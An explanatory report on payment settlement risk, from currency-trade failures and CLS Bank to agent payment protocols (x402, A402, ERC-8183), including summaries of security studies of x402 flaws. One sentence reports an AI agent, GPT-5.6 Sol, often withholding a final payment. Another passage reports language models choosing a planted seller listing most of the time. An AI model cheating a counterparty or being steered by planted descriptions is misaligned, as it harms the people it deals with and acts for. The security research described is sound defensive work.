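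Currencies were harder, because no single institution held accounts for both sides in both currencies. In 1990 the Bank of England linked payments by hand. The American investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert was collapsing, and the trading partners of its London currency business would not pay first. The London business would not either, because it feared that its partners would keep the money to cover what other Drexel companies owed them. The Bank of England had the partners pay into accounts in its own name, told Drexel when the money had arrived, and released it once Drexel had made its own payment. This took a week, and according to the BIS it worked partly because the London business was solvent and everybody accepted the Bank as neutral.

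The usual gap between paying one currency and receiving the other was also longer than the few hours between time zones. The BIS measures a bank's exposure from when it can no longer cancel its own payment until it has received the other currency with finality. Central banks surveyed about 80 banks and found that this period typically lasted one to two business days, and that many banks needed another day or two to find out whether the money had arrived. A bank could therefore have three days' worth of trades at risk, and the amount at risk with a single counterparty could exceed its entire capital.

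Safety measures in one country could cause losses in another. When the bank BCCI failed in July 1991, a London institution had already paid it sterling in exchange for dollars. BCCI had ordered the dollar payment the day before, but a credit limit meant to protect American banks from one another held the payment in a queue from 7 a.m. until nearly 4 p.m. By then liquidators had taken over BCCI, and its New York bank cancelled the payment.

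### One trade through CLS Bank

CLS Bank, which large international banks set up to settle currency trades, opened in September 2002. It uses payment versus payment, which is delivery versus payment with a currency on each side. It began with seven currencies and now settles eighteen.

Suppose bank X sells bank Y €100 million for $110 million, and both are members of CLS. Galati describes the timetable as it stood in 2002, in Central European Time. Both banks send CLS the details of the trade by midnight at the start of the settlement day, and CLS matches them. At 06:30 CLS tells each member how much to pay in, which is what it owes in each currency minus what it is due. If X is also buying €90 million from other members that day, it pays in €10 million. Members pay these sums into CLS's accounts at the central banks between 07:00 and 12:00, by hourly deadlines.

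CLS then settles the trade on its own books. It moves €100 million from X's euro account to Y's and, at the same moment, $110 million from Y's dollar account to X's. If Y fails before this, CLS makes neither transfer and X keeps its euros. If CLS had settled Morgan's trade this way in 1974, Morgan would have kept its marks.

CLS can make the entries before Y has paid in the full $110 million. It requires each member's total balance across all currencies to stay at or above zero, and it values the currencies a member holds at a discount for safety. Suppose the discount is 5% and Y has no other trades. After the entries, Y holds €100 million, which CLS counts as $104.5 million, and is short $110 million. Y must therefore have paid in at least $5.5 million beforehand.

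If Y then fails without paying the rest, CLS still owes X $110 million. CLS holds Y's €100 million and $5.5 million, and can swap the euros for dollars with banks that have agreed in advance to supply dollars. It would fall short only if the euro lost more than 5% in those few hours, and the surviving members would share that loss. CLS also caps how far a member's balance can fall below zero in any one currency, because the banks that supply currencies have agreed to limited amounts. If several members failed on the same day, X might receive the full value it is owed, but in a different currency.

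### What the link leaves uncovered

If Y fails before the trade settles, X still has euros and needs dollars. Suppose the euro has fallen from $1.10 to $1.05 since they agreed. X's €100 million now buys $105 million, so X's replacement cost is $5 million. If X has also promised the dollars to somebody else that afternoon, it has to borrow them at short notice.

Both sides must also have funds ready on time. CLS reduces the sums by netting, but members still need particular currencies by particular hours, sometimes outside their own business day. To make this easier, a member that has to pay in a lot of euros and is due a lot of dollars can arrange a swap with a member in the opposite position. Half of the swap goes through CLS and reduces what both members must pay in. The other half settles outside CLS, which brings back some principal risk.

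In *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), BIS reports how banks settled more than $14 trillion of currency obligations on an average day in April 2025.

| Method | Share of the daily total | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payment versus payment | 36% | Replacement cost, late funds |
| Transfers within one banking group | 35% | A crisis traps money in one part of the group |
| Netting first, then paying the difference | 15% | Default on the difference |
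| Dealer controls the timing | 3% | The customer may have no such protection |
| Each side pays in full, separately | 10% | Loss of the full value |

The last row comes to more than $1.4 trillion a day. FX Markets' *FX settlement risk grows again in latest triennial survey* gives the previous survey's figure as $2.2 trillion, but that survey used a different method, so the lower figure does not show that the amount fell.

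A quarter of the unprotected amount, $347 billion, could have gone through a payment-versus-payment system. Banks sometimes did not use one because they missed the cut-off time, found the payment schedule too tight or worried about the correspondent banks that some of them use to pay into the system. The rest was ineligible, sometimes for more than one reason. For 57% of the ineligible amount, the counterparty had no access to such a system. For 36%, the system did not handle the currency pair, and for 37% it did not handle the type of trade, such as one settled on the day it is agreed, which misses the submission deadline.

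Little of the progress since 2006 came from linking payments. Excluding transfers within banking groups, the unprotected share fell from 32% to 15%, but the share settled by payment versus payment rose only from 54% to 56%. Netting's share, which reflects trades offset against each other to leave less to pay, nearly doubled from 12% to 23%.

### KfW pays Lehman Brothers

On Monday 15 September 2008, the German state development bank KfW sent more than €300 million to the investment bank Lehman Brothers under a currency swap. Lehman filed for bankruptcy that day and never sent the $500 million due in return, so KfW became one of its creditors (DW, *Germany's "Dumbest Bank" to Press Charges Against Own Staff*, 2008). Early reports put the transfer at €300 million, DW's *Banking Blunder* (2008) raised the figure to €350 million, and Reuters' *Officials search KfW state bank in funds transfer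 probe* gives €319 million.

DW reports that the payment left hours before Lehman declared itself insolvent. But the German government told the Bundestag that the public had learned of the filing early that morning, German time, so a payment during the German working day would have come after the announcement. Lehman's troubles had also been the main news story on Sunday.

Accounts of what went wrong conflict. *Why are they throwing money away?*, by Kirchfeld and Parkin, cites a KfW spokesman who said the payment was automated and KfW could not halt it after approving it. Dawn later reported that the bank had failed to refresh a check on its counterparty that would have blocked the transfer. The Local's *KfW transfer to Lehman reportedly no mistake* (2008) cites a German newspaper report that staff saw the danger over the weekend and chose to let the swap go ahead. If so, better software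 alone would not have helped. In the other two accounts, the program did what KfW had set it to do, relying on an approval given when Lehman still looked sound. Payment versus payment would have protected KfW in all three cases.

### A last check before paying

An agent that pays automatically can easily repeat KfW's mistake. Suppose B agrees on Monday to buy a token from another agent on Thursday, and schedules the payment immediately. If the seller's operator fails on Wednesday, the payment will still go out unless something stops it. B should therefore check on the operator again just before the deadline for cancelling, which may be earlier than B expects. BIS found that some automated procedures made it difficult or impossible for banks to cancel payments even before settlement day.

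The program that releases the money has to check for itself that the payment should still go ahead. At Manufacturers Hanover, somebody in the building knew about Herstatt six minutes before the payment, but that did not stop it. The program could check whether the counterparty has entered insolvency, whether its side of the exchange has arrived with finality, and whether anyone with the authority to cancel has done so.

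Such a check can also stop payments that ought to go out. Herstatt had already paid Delbrueck 31 million marks for the $12.5 million, at about 6 a.m. New York time. Had Delbrueck stopped its dollars, it would have held both sides of the exchange. In the days after Herstatt closed, banks also held back payments all at the same time. Agents that run on similar models and read the same news might do this within seconds, perhaps over a false report planted by a competitor. An agreement can limit this by specifying which events justify holding back, such as a court filing but not a rumour, and what happens to the money in the meantime.

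Even a good check on the other side doesn't protect B if that side collapses a minute later. Linking the payments is safer because B doesn't have to predict whether the other side will pay. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* points out that linking can also prevent gridlock, since neither side has to wait for the other's money before committing its own.

### Where linking suits agents

Two agents swapping digital assets can use the same principle as CLS. If both assets are on one blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers, a smart contract can ensure that either both transfers happen or neither does. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. BIS notes that private firms have begun to offer or develop currency settlement of this kind. Agents and blockchains can operate at any hour, so the midnight deadline that excludes same-day currency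 trades need not apply. If the assets are on separate ledgers, cryptographic methods can sometimes link the transfers without a central operator.

Linking two payments fully protects both agents only if both transfers are final. If the operator of one ledger can still reverse its transfer after the other is final, the agent receiving the reversible asset faces principal risk again. A token that represents a bank deposit or a bar of gold is also worth only what its issuer will pay for it. An agent that needs an existing system such as CLS may have to go through a member bank, and so depend on that bank, because CLS deals only with its members.

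Requiring agents to fund trades in advance prevents their copies from together promising more than the budget. In the earlier example, B had a budget of 800 and twenty copies that each promised to pay 80. If each copy had to lock up its 80 when it made the promise, the money would run out after ten deals. But B cannot use the locked money for anything else. At an interest rate of 5% a year, locking up $1 million costs about $137 a day. This is negligible for a swap that takes seconds but comes to about $4,100 over a month.

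Linking works much less well for the analysis that S sells to B. A program could release the file to B only if 80 moves to S at the same moment, so B could no longer take the analysis and refuse to pay. But S does the work before the exchange. If B has no money on Thursday, the exchange fails and S keeps its file, just as X keeps its euros. X can sell its euros to another bank, but S cannot resell the analysis, so S loses the same 60 as if it had delivered the work and never been paid.

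The program also cannot check whether the analysis is good. CLS only has to confirm that a payment is for the right amount, such as €100 million, but a file of the right size and format may contain careless work. To protect both sides, B would have to give up control of the 80 before S starts, and somebody would have to judge the work before S is paid.

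## x402: automatic payment for web services

Agents already buy from one another without putting the payment in escrow or having anyone judge the work. Most of these purchases are tiny, and many run on x402, a standard that lets a program request something on the web and pay for it in the same exchange of messages. The name comes from HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which the protocol's designers reserved long ago and left almost unused.

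The American cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025. It later gave the standard to a foundation that began formal operations in July 2026, backed by companies including Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe (Dautner, *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*, 2026). In November the foundation added a board seat for PayPal (EconoTimes, *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation*, 2026).

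Researchers counted 136.7 million payments on Base, the blockchain that x402 uses most. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. The researchers warned that such totals are little evidence that anyone delivered a service, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps as Study Finds Base Payments Cannot Verify* (2026).

### One paid request

Suppose B wants a piece of market data that S sells for one cent. Coinbase's *x402*, the standard's public code repository, describes the usual sequence of steps.

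B's program requests the data from S's server. The server replies with code 402, a price, the currency and blockchain it accepts, and the account to pay. The currency is usually USDC, a digital token that its issuer redeems for one dollar.

B then signs an authorization, which contains six values in *x402 Specification v2*: the paying account, the receiving account, the amount, the times when the authorization becomes valid and expires, and a random number that lets the blockchain accept the authorization only once. In the specification's example, the authorization is valid for 65 seconds. The web address of the data is sent alongside, but B's signature does not cover it, so the signature does not establish what B is paying for.

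B repeats its request with the authorization attached. S passes this to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain for S. The facilitator checks the signature, dates and amount, looks up whether B's account holds enough money, and simulates the transfer. Cloudflare's *x402* points out that the facilitator never holds the money. The facilitator's check also does not lock the money in B's account.

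If the check succeeds, S does the work. The facilitator then submits the authorization to the blockchain, which moves the cent from B to S. Once the blockchain confirms the transfer, S sends the data with a reference to the payment.

| Moment | S's side | B's side | Who can lose what |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has signed | Nothing done | Money still in B's account, but S can collect it | B, the price |
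| S has done the work | Cost spent, nothing delivered | Money still in B's account | S, the cost of the work |
| The payment has settled | Nothing delivered | Paid in full | B, the price |
| S has sent the data | Delivered | Paid in full | B, if the data are bad |

The standard also lets S deliver the data before the payment settles, which is faster for B but means S might not get paid.

The time between payment and delivery is short. Coinbase aims to settle 95% of payments within 0.9 seconds on Base and 1.5 seconds on Solana, another blockchain. But a seller can still keep the money and send nothing. B cannot reverse a settled payment, and gets a refund only if S chooses to send the money back. Coinbase acknowledges that this leaves buyers responsible for choosing whom they pay. The rival Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) has no refund procedure of its own either, according to MPP's *Refunds*.

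Buyers can limit their losses by capping each payment and their total spending over a period. They get less help in choosing a seller. Coinbase's catalogue, the Bazaar, lists services once they have settled a payment, but a listing doesn't guarantee that a service's answers are correct.

Payments can also go wrong when both parties are honest. If the blockchain has not confirmed a payment in time, the facilitator reports it as pending. A buyer that mistakes this for a failure and signs a second authorization may pay twice, so Coinbase tells developers to check the outcome of the first transaction before retrying.

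### Two security studies

Two teams published security studies of x402 in May 2026. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) built a formal model of the standard and sent more than 25,000 payment requests through a test system in 48 configurations. They also inspected three of the software kits developers use to add x402 to a service, and probed four public services on a test network, where the money has no real value.

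In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from five rules that a correct deployment should obey, one of which is that one authorization buys one delivery. They looked for violations in Coinbase's four official kits, its live facilitator, and a service that sells AI model output and runs on software from the firm Thirdweb.

Most of the failures left the seller unpaid. Some servers did not record that they had already honoured an authorization. In one test, a public service delivered 248 times for a single settled payment. On Coinbase's live facilitator, Ling and colleagues got a second delivery in three of fifty rounds. The blockchain moved the money only once each time, but it does not control how often a web server replies.

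Many web services keep copies of recent replies to save work, which can also give paid material to people who haven't paid. When a paid reply carried no instruction against keeping copies, one common web server gave its copy to all 1,000 requesters who had not paid. With the instruction, it gave the copy to none.

The largest losses came with variable prices. Under a scheme called "upto", B authorizes a maximum and S charges the actual cost afterwards, which suits AI models because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. The Thirdweb service checked that each buyer could pay a small minimum, then started sending. In one trial it served 50 requests and collected payment for four, and 98% of the value went unpaid. In another it served 50 and collected for five, because the facilitator limited how many payments it would settle per second but not how many it would check. The first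 trial resembles the twenty copies of B that each found 800 in the account. Each check was correct when the facilitator made it, but none set any money aside.

Servers that deliver before a payment is final also risk going unpaid, because a blockchain can drop a recent transaction. Zelin Li and colleagues set a simulated blockchain to reverse 5% of payments and report that up to 5.18% of requests went unpaid as a result, so that figure mostly reflects their assumption. They saw no reversals on the test network. Waiting for twelve more blocks made the risk negligible in the simulation but took a median of 25 seconds, which is a long time for a one-cent lookup.

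The opposite failure, in which B pays and gets nothing, can happen even when the seller is honest. In the common form of x402, anyone who sees B's authorization in transit can submit it to the blockchain. The money still goes to S, but when S's facilitator then tries to collect, the authorization has already been used, so S's server refuses the request. Zelin Li and colleagues produced this failure once on a live test service, but did not show how often it happens.

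A third kind of mismatch arises because the payment message B signs does not name the item. In all 100 of Ling and colleagues' trials, a payment for one item gave access to another at the same price. S still receives the right amount, but may have sold something meant to be scarce or restricted. None of the kits that either team inspected reliably prevented this.

Ling and colleagues also prove that part of the problem with variable prices has no technical fix as long as the price depends only on what the buyer can see. A reasoning model writes hidden text before it answers, and S pays for that text too. Suppose two answers look identical, but one costs S 1 cent to produce and the other 9. S has to charge the same price, *P* cents, for both. The buyer of the cheap answer pays *P* times its cost, and the expensive answer costs S 9/*P* times the price. The two ratios multiply to 9, so at least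 one of them is 3 or more. At a price of 3 cents, S charges one buyer three times the cost and loses 6 cents on the other, and a hostile buyer can make sure that it always gets the expensive answer.

Both studies describe weaknesses, but neither shows how often anyone exploits them. The "upto" scheme, where the worst losses occurred, accounted for under 1% of the services that Ling and colleagues counted in Coinbase's catalogue. They found hardly any failed settlements on the blockchain, but a service that a buyer gets for free may leave no record there. Both teams reported their findings to the companies concerned, and Coinbase now says it protects authorizations against reuse. The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents' Token* (2026) reports that developers have since fixed three more flaws, one of which could have let a malicious seller take an agent's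 full balance.

Neither study covers the simplest fraud, in which a seller takes the money and sends nothing. Zelin Li and colleagues assumed that sellers follow the protocol, and Ling and colleagues studied dishonest buyers and outsiders. Zelin Li and colleagues also tested how easily a seller could attract customers, by adding one listing with a carefully written description to each category of a simulated catalogue. Three language models, including GPT-5.3, chose that listing 69% to 72% of the time, so relying on a language model to choose sellers carefully is weak protection against dishonest ones.

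### The last message

Better code can fix most of these flaws, but it can't remove the risk that one side performs and the other then stops. Computer scientists call an exchange fair if it ends either with both parties having what they were promised or with neither having gained anything. No deterministic protocol can guarantee a fair exchange between two parties that distrust each other unless there is a third party that both trust. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that in networks where messages arrive on time but participants may cheat, fair exchange is impossible unless everybody can identify, in advance, a participant that they all trust.

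The reason is that one party always receives its complete item first. Suppose S and B trade two digital items by sending messages only to each other. Each message adds only to what its receiver has, so no single message can complete both items. If B's item is completed first, S still needs something that only B can send, and B no longer has a reason to send it. Adding a receipt or a confirmation changes which message creates this imbalance, but there is always one. Sending at the same moment doesn't help, because a cheat can hold back its message until it has read the other's.

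The word "deterministic" is there because randomness can make the risk small, though not zero. If neither side knows which message will be decisive, a cheat has to guess when to stop and will usually guess wrong.

A trusted third party makes the problem easy. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two strangers who want to reveal their identities to each other simultaneously. Each sends a digital identity card to the third party, which forwards the cards only when it has both. But the third party has to handle every exchange, including the great majority in which nobody would have cheated.

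Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol that calls on the third party only if somebody cheats or crashes. In outline, B first sends S its signature on the payment, sealed so that only the third party can open it. S can verify that the right signature is inside but can't use it. S then sends its item, and B sends the signature openly. If B goes silent, S takes the sealed signature and the item to the third party, which gives S the opened signature and B the item. If S never responds, B can have the third party cancel the offer. Either side can therefore end the exchange fairly without the other's help.

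A blockchain can serve as the trusted third party for anything that happens on it, but in x402 only the payment happens there. The data travel over the ordinary web, so the blockchain cannot be used to check whether they arrived, and the facilitator does not hold the money or the data in escrow. x402 therefore has a trusted party for the payment but none for the delivery of the data.

### Swaps with a shared lock

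When both halves of a deal are on blockchains, even separate ones, the parties can lock them with the same secret. The method relies on a hash function, which turns any secret into a fixed-length number. Anyone who has the secret can compute the number, but nobody can feasibly recover the secret from the number.

Suppose agent X owns a token worth $100 on one blockchain, and agent Y owns 100 digital dollars on another.

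1. X picks a secret, computes its hash, and locks its token in a smart contract. The contract pays Y if Y presents the secret within 48 hours, and otherwise returns the token to X.
2. Y sees the hash and locks its $100 under the same hash. This contract pays X if X presents the secret within 24 hours, and otherwise returns the money to Y.
3. X presents the secret to Y's contract and collects the $100. This makes the secret public.
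4. Y copies the secret and uses it to collect the token.

If X never presents the secret, both get their property back. Y's contract has the shorter deadline so that Y always has at least a day to act after X has collected. If both contracts expired at the same time, X could collect in the last second and leave Y no time. The swap does not contradict the impossibility result, because both agents trust the two blockchains to apply the contracts and keep time. Y also has to stay online, because if it crashes for two days after X has collected, X gets both the money and the token.

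Like payment versus payment, the swap protects the full value but leaves the risk of a price change. X controls that risk here because it has up to 24 hours to decide whether to go ahead after Y locks its dollars. X will let the swap lapse and keep the token if its price rises to $110, but will complete the swap for $100 if the price falls to $90. If both are equally likely, Y loses $10 half the time and gains nothing the other half, an average cost of $5. X therefore holds an option, which is the right but not the duty to sell at a fixed price. Option holders normally pay for that right, but X gets it free.

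Software agents would be good at exploiting this, since they can watch a price all day and decide at the last second. Y can ask X for a non-refundable $5 fee upfront or insist on shorter deadlines. But if the deadlines are too short, a slow blockchain could make Y miss its turn and lose everything. The x402 documentation mentions hash-locked transfers only as a possible addition to a future version.

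### Tying payment to execution in hardware

A service such as a database query or a model's answer isn't on a blockchain, so a contract there can't lock it. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026), by a different team from *Five Attacks*, proposes using trusted hardware to bring the service into the exchange. Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. They can also sign a statement identifying the program running there, which outsiders can check.

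A402 builds on payment channels. B locks, say, $100 on a blockchain once. B and S then agree on each payment by signing a new division of the money, such as $90 for B and $10 for S, and only the last division has to be recorded on the blockchain. This is fast and cheap, but whoever acts first can be cheated. If B signs before S does the work, S can close the channel and take the $10 without doing it, and if S works first, B can refuse to sign.

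A402 replaces B's signature with an unfinished one. S can complete it only with a secret number, and anyone who has both the unfinished and completed signatures can calculate that number. If the number also decrypts the result, S cannot collect the $10 without handing the result over. The hardware ensures that the result comes from the program S promised to run, so S cannot encrypt random data and sell the key.

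The prototype handled up to 2,875 requests per second with a delay of about 350 milliseconds. Its blockchain costs stay constant however many requests a channel carries, whereas x402 normally incurs a transaction fee for each request. Yue Li and colleagues report improvements over x402 of several orders of magnitude, but they built the system on Bitcoin and Ethereum, which confirm payments slowly. The gain in speed would be much smaller compared with x402 on Base, where the target time is 0.9 seconds.

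The design still relies on a third party, the maker of the chip. Yue Li and colleagues assume that the maker's signed statements are honest and that nobody can break into the sealed area. They exclude side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or memory use, although researchers have extracted secrets from such chips that way. A flaw could affect every seller with the same processor. The design does protect against some smaller failures. For example, if the service that manages the payment channels shuts down, both sides can still recover their money through the blockchain.

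### Payment in small instalments

Without a third party, S and B can still use instalments. If they split a $1,000 job into 100 equal parts, S is never owed more than $10. Ling and colleagues use this approach against buyers who disconnect before paying for a long answer from an AI model. Their server collects payment after every 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and stops if a payment fails. This limited the loss to a tenth of a cent per interruption. Together with two other defences, it added about 3% to the response time.

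More instalments reduce the loss but cost more in fees. Coinbase's facilitator charges $0.001 per payment after the first thousand each month. Let *V* be the value of the job, *p* the chance that B stops paying at some point, *f* the fee and *n* the number of instalments. S expects to lose *pV*/*n* to default and pays *nf* in fees. The total is smallest when *n* is the square root of *pV*/*f*. For a $1,000 job and a 1% chance of default, that gives 100 instalments, with an expected loss of 10 cents and fees of 10 cents. For a one-cent request, the formula gives less than one, so the payment isn't worth splitting.

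Payment channels make instalments even cheaper, but they are harder to run. Coinbase withdrew its server software for one such scheme because the software could take a buyer's payment without passing it on to the seller.

B still has an incentive to withhold the last instalment, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did, but cheating now gains it only $10 instead of $1,000. B does better by paying if it expects more than $10 of profit from future business with S, which is a much easier condition to meet.

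Instalments can also expose B to hold-up. If the other parts don't work without the last one, as with the final module of a computer program, S can demand far more than $10 for it, because B has already paid $990 for parts it can't otherwise use.

### Which purchases this suits

For a one-cent lookup, x402's gaps matter little. B can set a spending cap, accept losing an occasional cent, and buy the same reading from three sellers if it doubts one. S risks just as little, provided its server records which authorizations it has honoured and stops any one buyer from making thousands of unpaid requests.

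x402 is a poor fit for S's sale of the analysis for 80. The work takes hours, so a 65-second authorization would expire long before S finished. A longer authorization would preserve S's right to collect, but B could spend the money before then because x402 checks the balance without locking it. S could instead charge the 80 before starting, which would fully protect S but leave B unprotected.

A hash lock would let the two exchange the file for the money at the end. S sends B the encrypted analysis, B locks 80 under the hash of the key, and S has to reveal the key to collect. This ensures that B gets the key if S collects the money, but not that the file contains what B expects. For some goods, a contract can check that too before paying. If B is buying the prime factors of a large number, the contract can multiply them and pay only if the product is right. If B is buying a computer program,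 the contract can pay only if the program passes agreed tests, which works as long as the tests cover what B cares about.

S's analysis has no such test. A402's hardware could prove that S ran the agreed model on B's records and that B received the model's exact output, but the payment would go through even if the model had misread a column.

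## ERC-8183: escrow for jobs between agents

Strangers trading online had S and B's problem long before AI agents existed. On the Chinese marketplace Taobao, buyers did not want to pay before the goods arrived, and sellers did not want to ship before they were paid. In 2003 Taobao introduced Alipay, which held the buyer's payment in escrow until the buyer confirmed delivery. If the buyer never responded, the seller got the money after a set number of days. Taobao ruled on disputes.

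Escrow works only if the holder of the money is honest too. Evolution, a hidden website that dealt mostly in drugs and stolen data, also held its buyers' payments in escrow. In March 2015 its operators shut the site and took the bitcoins they were holding, worth about $12 million by common estimates, so buyers and sellers lost money even when neither had cheated the other.

A smart contract can hold the money instead, so that no operator can steal it. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposed a standard contract of this kind in February. An ERC is a proposal for how contracts on the Ethereum blockchain should behave, so that programs by different developers can work together. Critics in the proposal's public forum thread, also called *ERC-8183*, objected that it describes ordinary escrow and has nothing to do with AI. They are right that the contract treats people and agents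 alike, but its designers intended it for agents.

### One job from start to finish

Every job has a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator. Suppose B is the client and S is the provider. The analysis is now worth 150 to B, the fee is 100, and the work still costs S 60.

B creates the job by recording a description, an expiry time and the evaluator's blockchain address. Once B and S have agreed on the fee, B pays it into the contract. S does the work elsewhere and submits a short reference to it, such as a hash of the file. The evaluator then approves or rejects. The standard permits only these moves:

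| From | To | Who can act | What happens to the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Funded | Client | Goes into the contract |
| Open | Rejected | Client | The contract holds nothing yet |
| Funded | Submitted | Provider | Stays in the contract |
| Funded | Rejected | Evaluator | Returns to the client |
| Submitted | Completed | Evaluator | Goes to the provider, minus any charges |
| Submitted | Rejected | Evaluator | Returns to the client |
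| Funded or Submitted | Expired | Anyone, once the expiry time has passed | Returns to the client |

Once B has funded the job, neither B nor S can withdraw the money alone. B also cannot spend the 100 elsewhere or let its copies promise it again. But the evaluator's decision is final, because the standard has no appeal. The evaluator can reject the job before S submits anything, when S may already have spent half of its 60.

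The sample code that Crapis and colleagues publish with the standard omits a check that the standard requires. The contract must refuse B's payment if the fee differs from the one B expects, because S could otherwise raise the fee just before B pays. Without this check, if B has authorized the contract to draw up to 500, S could turn a job for 100 into one for 500.

The sample code also brings back part of the Evolution problem, because an administrator can replace the program while it holds clients' money and can raise the platform's charge to as much as 100% of the fee. The contract applies whatever charge is in force when the evaluator approves. Before S relies on such a contract, it should check who holds the administrator's key and whether changes take effect immediately.

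### A draft with little use so far

The standard was still a draft in late November 2026. In *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce*, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced that it was joining as a co-author and would add staged payouts. The November draft still lists the original four authors and releases the whole fee at once.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026), a survey of the security of trading agents, describes use of the standard as limited and largely tied to one platform, Virtuals Protocol. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that World Chain, another blockchain, announced its adoption of the standard in March, but the announcement doesn't show that anyone has hired an agent there.

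Developers in the forum thread have reported a few deployments. The developer of CardZero, a payment wallet for agents, said its version had handled real money since April. It was still in beta, and the developer advised users to keep less than $100 in each wallet. A single key controlled upgrades, although the developer planned to require approval from two of three keyholders and a 48-hour wait.

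A second team posted five trial jobs in May, each for 5 units of play money. Two expired because a script had set a two-hour deadline, which was too short for the people running the evaluation. The evaluator rejected a third because it could not retrieve the work. The other two were completed, including a rerun of the rejected job. Five jobs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but none of the three failures was related to the quality of the work. In the August discussion, the team still had no date for an outside audit of its code.

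### When the evaluator stays silent

Suppose S submits a good analysis and the evaluator does nothing, perhaps because its server is down. Once the job expires, anyone can trigger the refund. B then gets its 100 back, and S has lost 60. B may already have the analysis too, because the file travels outside the blockchain.

At a price of 100, S should accept the job only if *p*, the probability that the evaluator approves good work before a refund, is at least 0.6, the same threshold as with a bare promise. Silence, honest mistakes and bad faith all count equally as failures to approve, since S loses the same amount in each case. If the platform and evaluator take 7 of the 100, the threshold rises to 60/93, or about 0.65.

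B might benefit from the evaluator's silence. If the evaluator approves, B pays 100 for something worth 150 and gains 50. If the job expires after B has received the file, B pays nothing and gains 150. B also chose the evaluator, so it could pay the evaluator almost 100 to do nothing and still come out ahead, and an outside observer couldn't tell this from a broken server.

S can remove that temptation by sending the file only to the evaluator until the evaluator approves. B would then get nothing from an expired job, instead of gaining 50. But S would still lose its 60 if the server really were down, and S would have to trust the evaluator not to pass the file to B.

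S should also check the expiry time. The sample code accepts jobs that expire as little as five minutes after B creates them. CardZero's developer suggested that wallets refuse to fund any job that expires in less than a day, because short deadlines cause failures that look like the provider's fault.

In the sample code, the evaluator can still approve a job after its deadline if nobody has triggered the refund. Whichever transaction reaches the blockchain first, the approval or the refund, decides who gets the money. An agent acting for B could submit the refund in the first second after expiry, so S should not count on a late approval.

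Alipay did the opposite and eventually paid the seller if the buyer said nothing. A participant in the ERC-8183 thread proposed a similar default, arguing that disputes should be rare in a healthy market. The drawback is that S could submit an empty file and hope nobody looks at it in time. Still, B picks the evaluator and can choose one with a backup, so it makes more sense for B to bear the cost when an evaluator is merely offline. Paying S after a fixed period without an objection would do this, provided B has a real chance to object.

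### The client as its own evaluator

The standard lets B name itself as the evaluator. This saves the cost of a third party and suits a client who will want to hire S again. For a single job, however, S has only B's promise to rely on, because B can take the file and reject it. One contributor to the forum thread pointed out that the provider then has no recourse.

The escrow still removes the risk that B runs out of funds, but not the risk that B chooses not to pay, so "funds in escrow" on a listing does not mean the fee is safe. An agent can easily check whether the client's and evaluator's addresses match, but B can use a second address that nobody links to B.

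B can also block payment through a hook, an optional extra contract that runs before and after most steps of the job. A hook might check S's reputation or split the fee among several people. B chooses the hook when creating the job, and if it returns an error, it can stop S from submitting or the evaluator from approving. By design, no hook can stop the refund at expiry. This protects B, but it also means that if a faulty or malicious hook blocks the job, B gets the money back. The sample code accepts only hooks that the administrator has approved, which helps S if the administrator is careful.

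### Capital that leaves before anything comes back

Some jobs require B to hand over capital for the agent to work with, as well as a fee. Crapis and colleagues give the example of a client hiring an agent to convert one digital currency into another.

Suppose B wants to convert 10,000 digital dollars into a different dollar token and offers S a fee of 100. When B funds the job, the fee goes into escrow, but a hook sends the 10,000 straight to S. S is supposed to buy the new tokens and deposit them with the hook when S submits its work. If the evaluator approves, the hook passes them to the recipient B has named.

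| How the job ends | The fee of 100 | The capital of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator approves | S | B's recipient gets the new tokens |
| S never submits and the job expires | Back to B | S keeps it |
| The evaluator rejects | Back to B | S gets the new tokens back |
| The evaluator stays silent and the job expires | Back to B | S can reclaim the new tokens |

B therefore recovers its capital only if the evaluator approves. S earns at most 100 by doing the job and keeps 10,000 in every other case. The specification lists as a safeguard that S cannot submit without depositing the tokens, but nothing makes S submit. B's capital is as much at risk as if B had sent it to a stranger, and holding the fee of 100 in escrow may make the arrangement look better protected than it is.

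When work is rejected, the deposit goes back to S. That would be right if S had bought the tokens with its own money, but it bought them with B's. A dishonest S could deposit the right amount, attach a useless report and hope for a rejection. If the evaluator then enforced the agreement strictly, B would lose 10,000.

For a simple conversion, the remedy is an atomic exchange, in which S supplies the new tokens from its own funds and a contract swaps them for B's 10,000 in one step. If S must have B's money first, for example to trade with it for a month, then S has to post collateral of equal value or an insurer has to cover the money. Crapis and colleagues recommend this kind of hook only for users who understand and accept the added complexity, and suggest simpler jobs for everyone else.

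### Testing approval and payment together

*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), an October review of the systems that agents use to trade, tested what happens between a verdict and a payment. Its first tests used simulated jobs rather than ERC-8183 itself. In the basic job, a provider sorts a list of numbers for a fee of 10. The tests varied whether payment required a valid approval, whether the task had a mechanical test, and whether the approval and the payment were on the same blockchain. Each of the eight resulting set-ups was run under fifteen conditions, such as a false approval or a delayed message, and with seven combinations of repairs, for a total of 840 runs.

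In eleven of the fifteen conditions, the provider's work deserved payment. For sorting jobs, the provider failed to get a usable approval in seven of those eleven. One repair reduced the failures to five by letting the provider run the sorting test itself if the evaluator was silent or wrongly rejected the work. In the remaining five, the evaluator had issued an unusable approval, such as one that named the wrong task or had expired, and the repair started only after silence or a rejection. A provider therefore needs a way to replace any approval that the payment contract will not accept.

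No such fix existed for jobs that need judgement. If only the evaluator can approve the work and it never responds, the provider has no way to get paid.

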